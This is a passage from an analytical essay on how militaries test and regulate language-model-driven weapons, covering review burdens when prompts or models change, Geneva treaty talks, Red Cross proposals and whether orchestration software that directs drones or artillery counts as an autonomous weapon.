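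The numbers grow quickly. If a unit uses ten standard prompts and four combinations of sensors, and the developer updates the model six times a year, there are

$$10 \times 4 \times 6 = 240$$

versions to examine in a year. If each needs the 3,000 or so faultless tests that show an error rate below 0.1 per cent, that makes 720,000 tests. In practice many versions would behave alike and could share results, but reviewers would need tests to find out which ones.

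A shorter check can catch the worst changes. If an update raised the error rate to 1 per cent, the chance of seeing at least one mistake in 300 repeat tests would be

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95$$

If it only doubled the error rate, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the same 300 tests would miss the change more often than not. Yet over thousands of strikes, the higher rate would double the number of wrongful attacks.

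The directive requires further testing of changes made to a weapon after its first operational tests. An approved weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets "substantially differ" from before. The drafters probably never had to consider whether a rewritten prompt counts as a changed algorithm. Rewriting a prompt changes no code, but the weapon may start attacking different targets.

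One solution is for an army to fix the model version, lock the prompt, limit orders to tested templates and ban memory between missions. This would make a language model much easier to review, but it would also remove much of the flexibility that made the model attractive. The June memorandum forbids suppliers to make material changes without approval, which helps prevent an unannounced update from invalidating a review. But it also orders agencies to adopt the most advanced commercial models quickly, and testing must start again with every new model.

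Other rules leave gaps or push for speed. The 2026 defence law requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but Basumallik and colleagues note that "major" means at least 500 users a year. A strike-planning system with 40 trained operators might not qualify. In September Hegseth asked for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of lawyers receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be enough to review a weapon that shoots at uncrewed machines, but it would be a poor precedent for weapons that have to distinguish civilian trucks from military ones.

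### Two more years in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In November 2026 the treaty's members gave themselves two more years to work out an agreement, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

According to the Congressional Research Service, a growing number of states and organisations want autonomous weapons regulated or banned on ethical grounds. Campaigners count more than 120 governments in favour of a binding treaty. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't adequately predict, and for limits on what the rest can target and on where and how long they can operate. Russia long argued that existing law is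 enough, and in December 2024 it was one of three states to vote against a United Nations resolution on the subject, which 166 supported. The United States also resisted a binding treaty, preferring national reviews and voluntary commitments.

The Geneva forum works by consensus, so either country can block a binding text. Treaty supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as others did for landmines, but a treaty without the main military powers would not cover most of the relevant weapons.

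The Red Cross's proposals would cover a different set of weapons from a rule requiring human approval. Its proposed ban on targeting people would cover the drones that reportedly attacked soldiers near Bakhmut and the unfinished Russian swarm that could select people. It might not cover the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, if investigators are right that its software was searching for propane tanks.

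The same month, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither phrase would require much, because the commander who sends a drone to a road for half an hour is involved and might claim to be in control. The two countries were more specific in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

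### An orchestrator with no weapon of its own

Most of these rules are written around weapons, so they are hard to apply to software that only directs other machines. A 2025 draft of the Geneva text described an autonomous weapon as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. Because this description covers combinations, if the planning software Fury picks a truck and sends an explosive drone into it, Fury and the drone together fit the description, even though Fury alone contains no explosive.

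The combination is no longer autonomous under that wording if a person stands anywhere between the software and the weapon. Suppose the same software picks the truck and sends its coordinates to an artillery crew, who load the gun and fire. The gunners see only the coordinates, so they have no way to know if the software chose the wrong truck, yet they may be the only people who could have refused to fire. The CSIS definition, which covers software that commands weapons, has the same gap in its narrower form. The House bill would cover this case because it includes recommendations, but it would bind only the Pentagon.

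This is close to Davidovic's worry that important judgments move to the software before anyone is asked to approve. One fix would be to count a person's intervention only if they had examined the evidence for the target, wherever they sat. Ordinary artillery would still meet this test, since gunners who can't see a target have long relied on coordinates from an observer who can see it.
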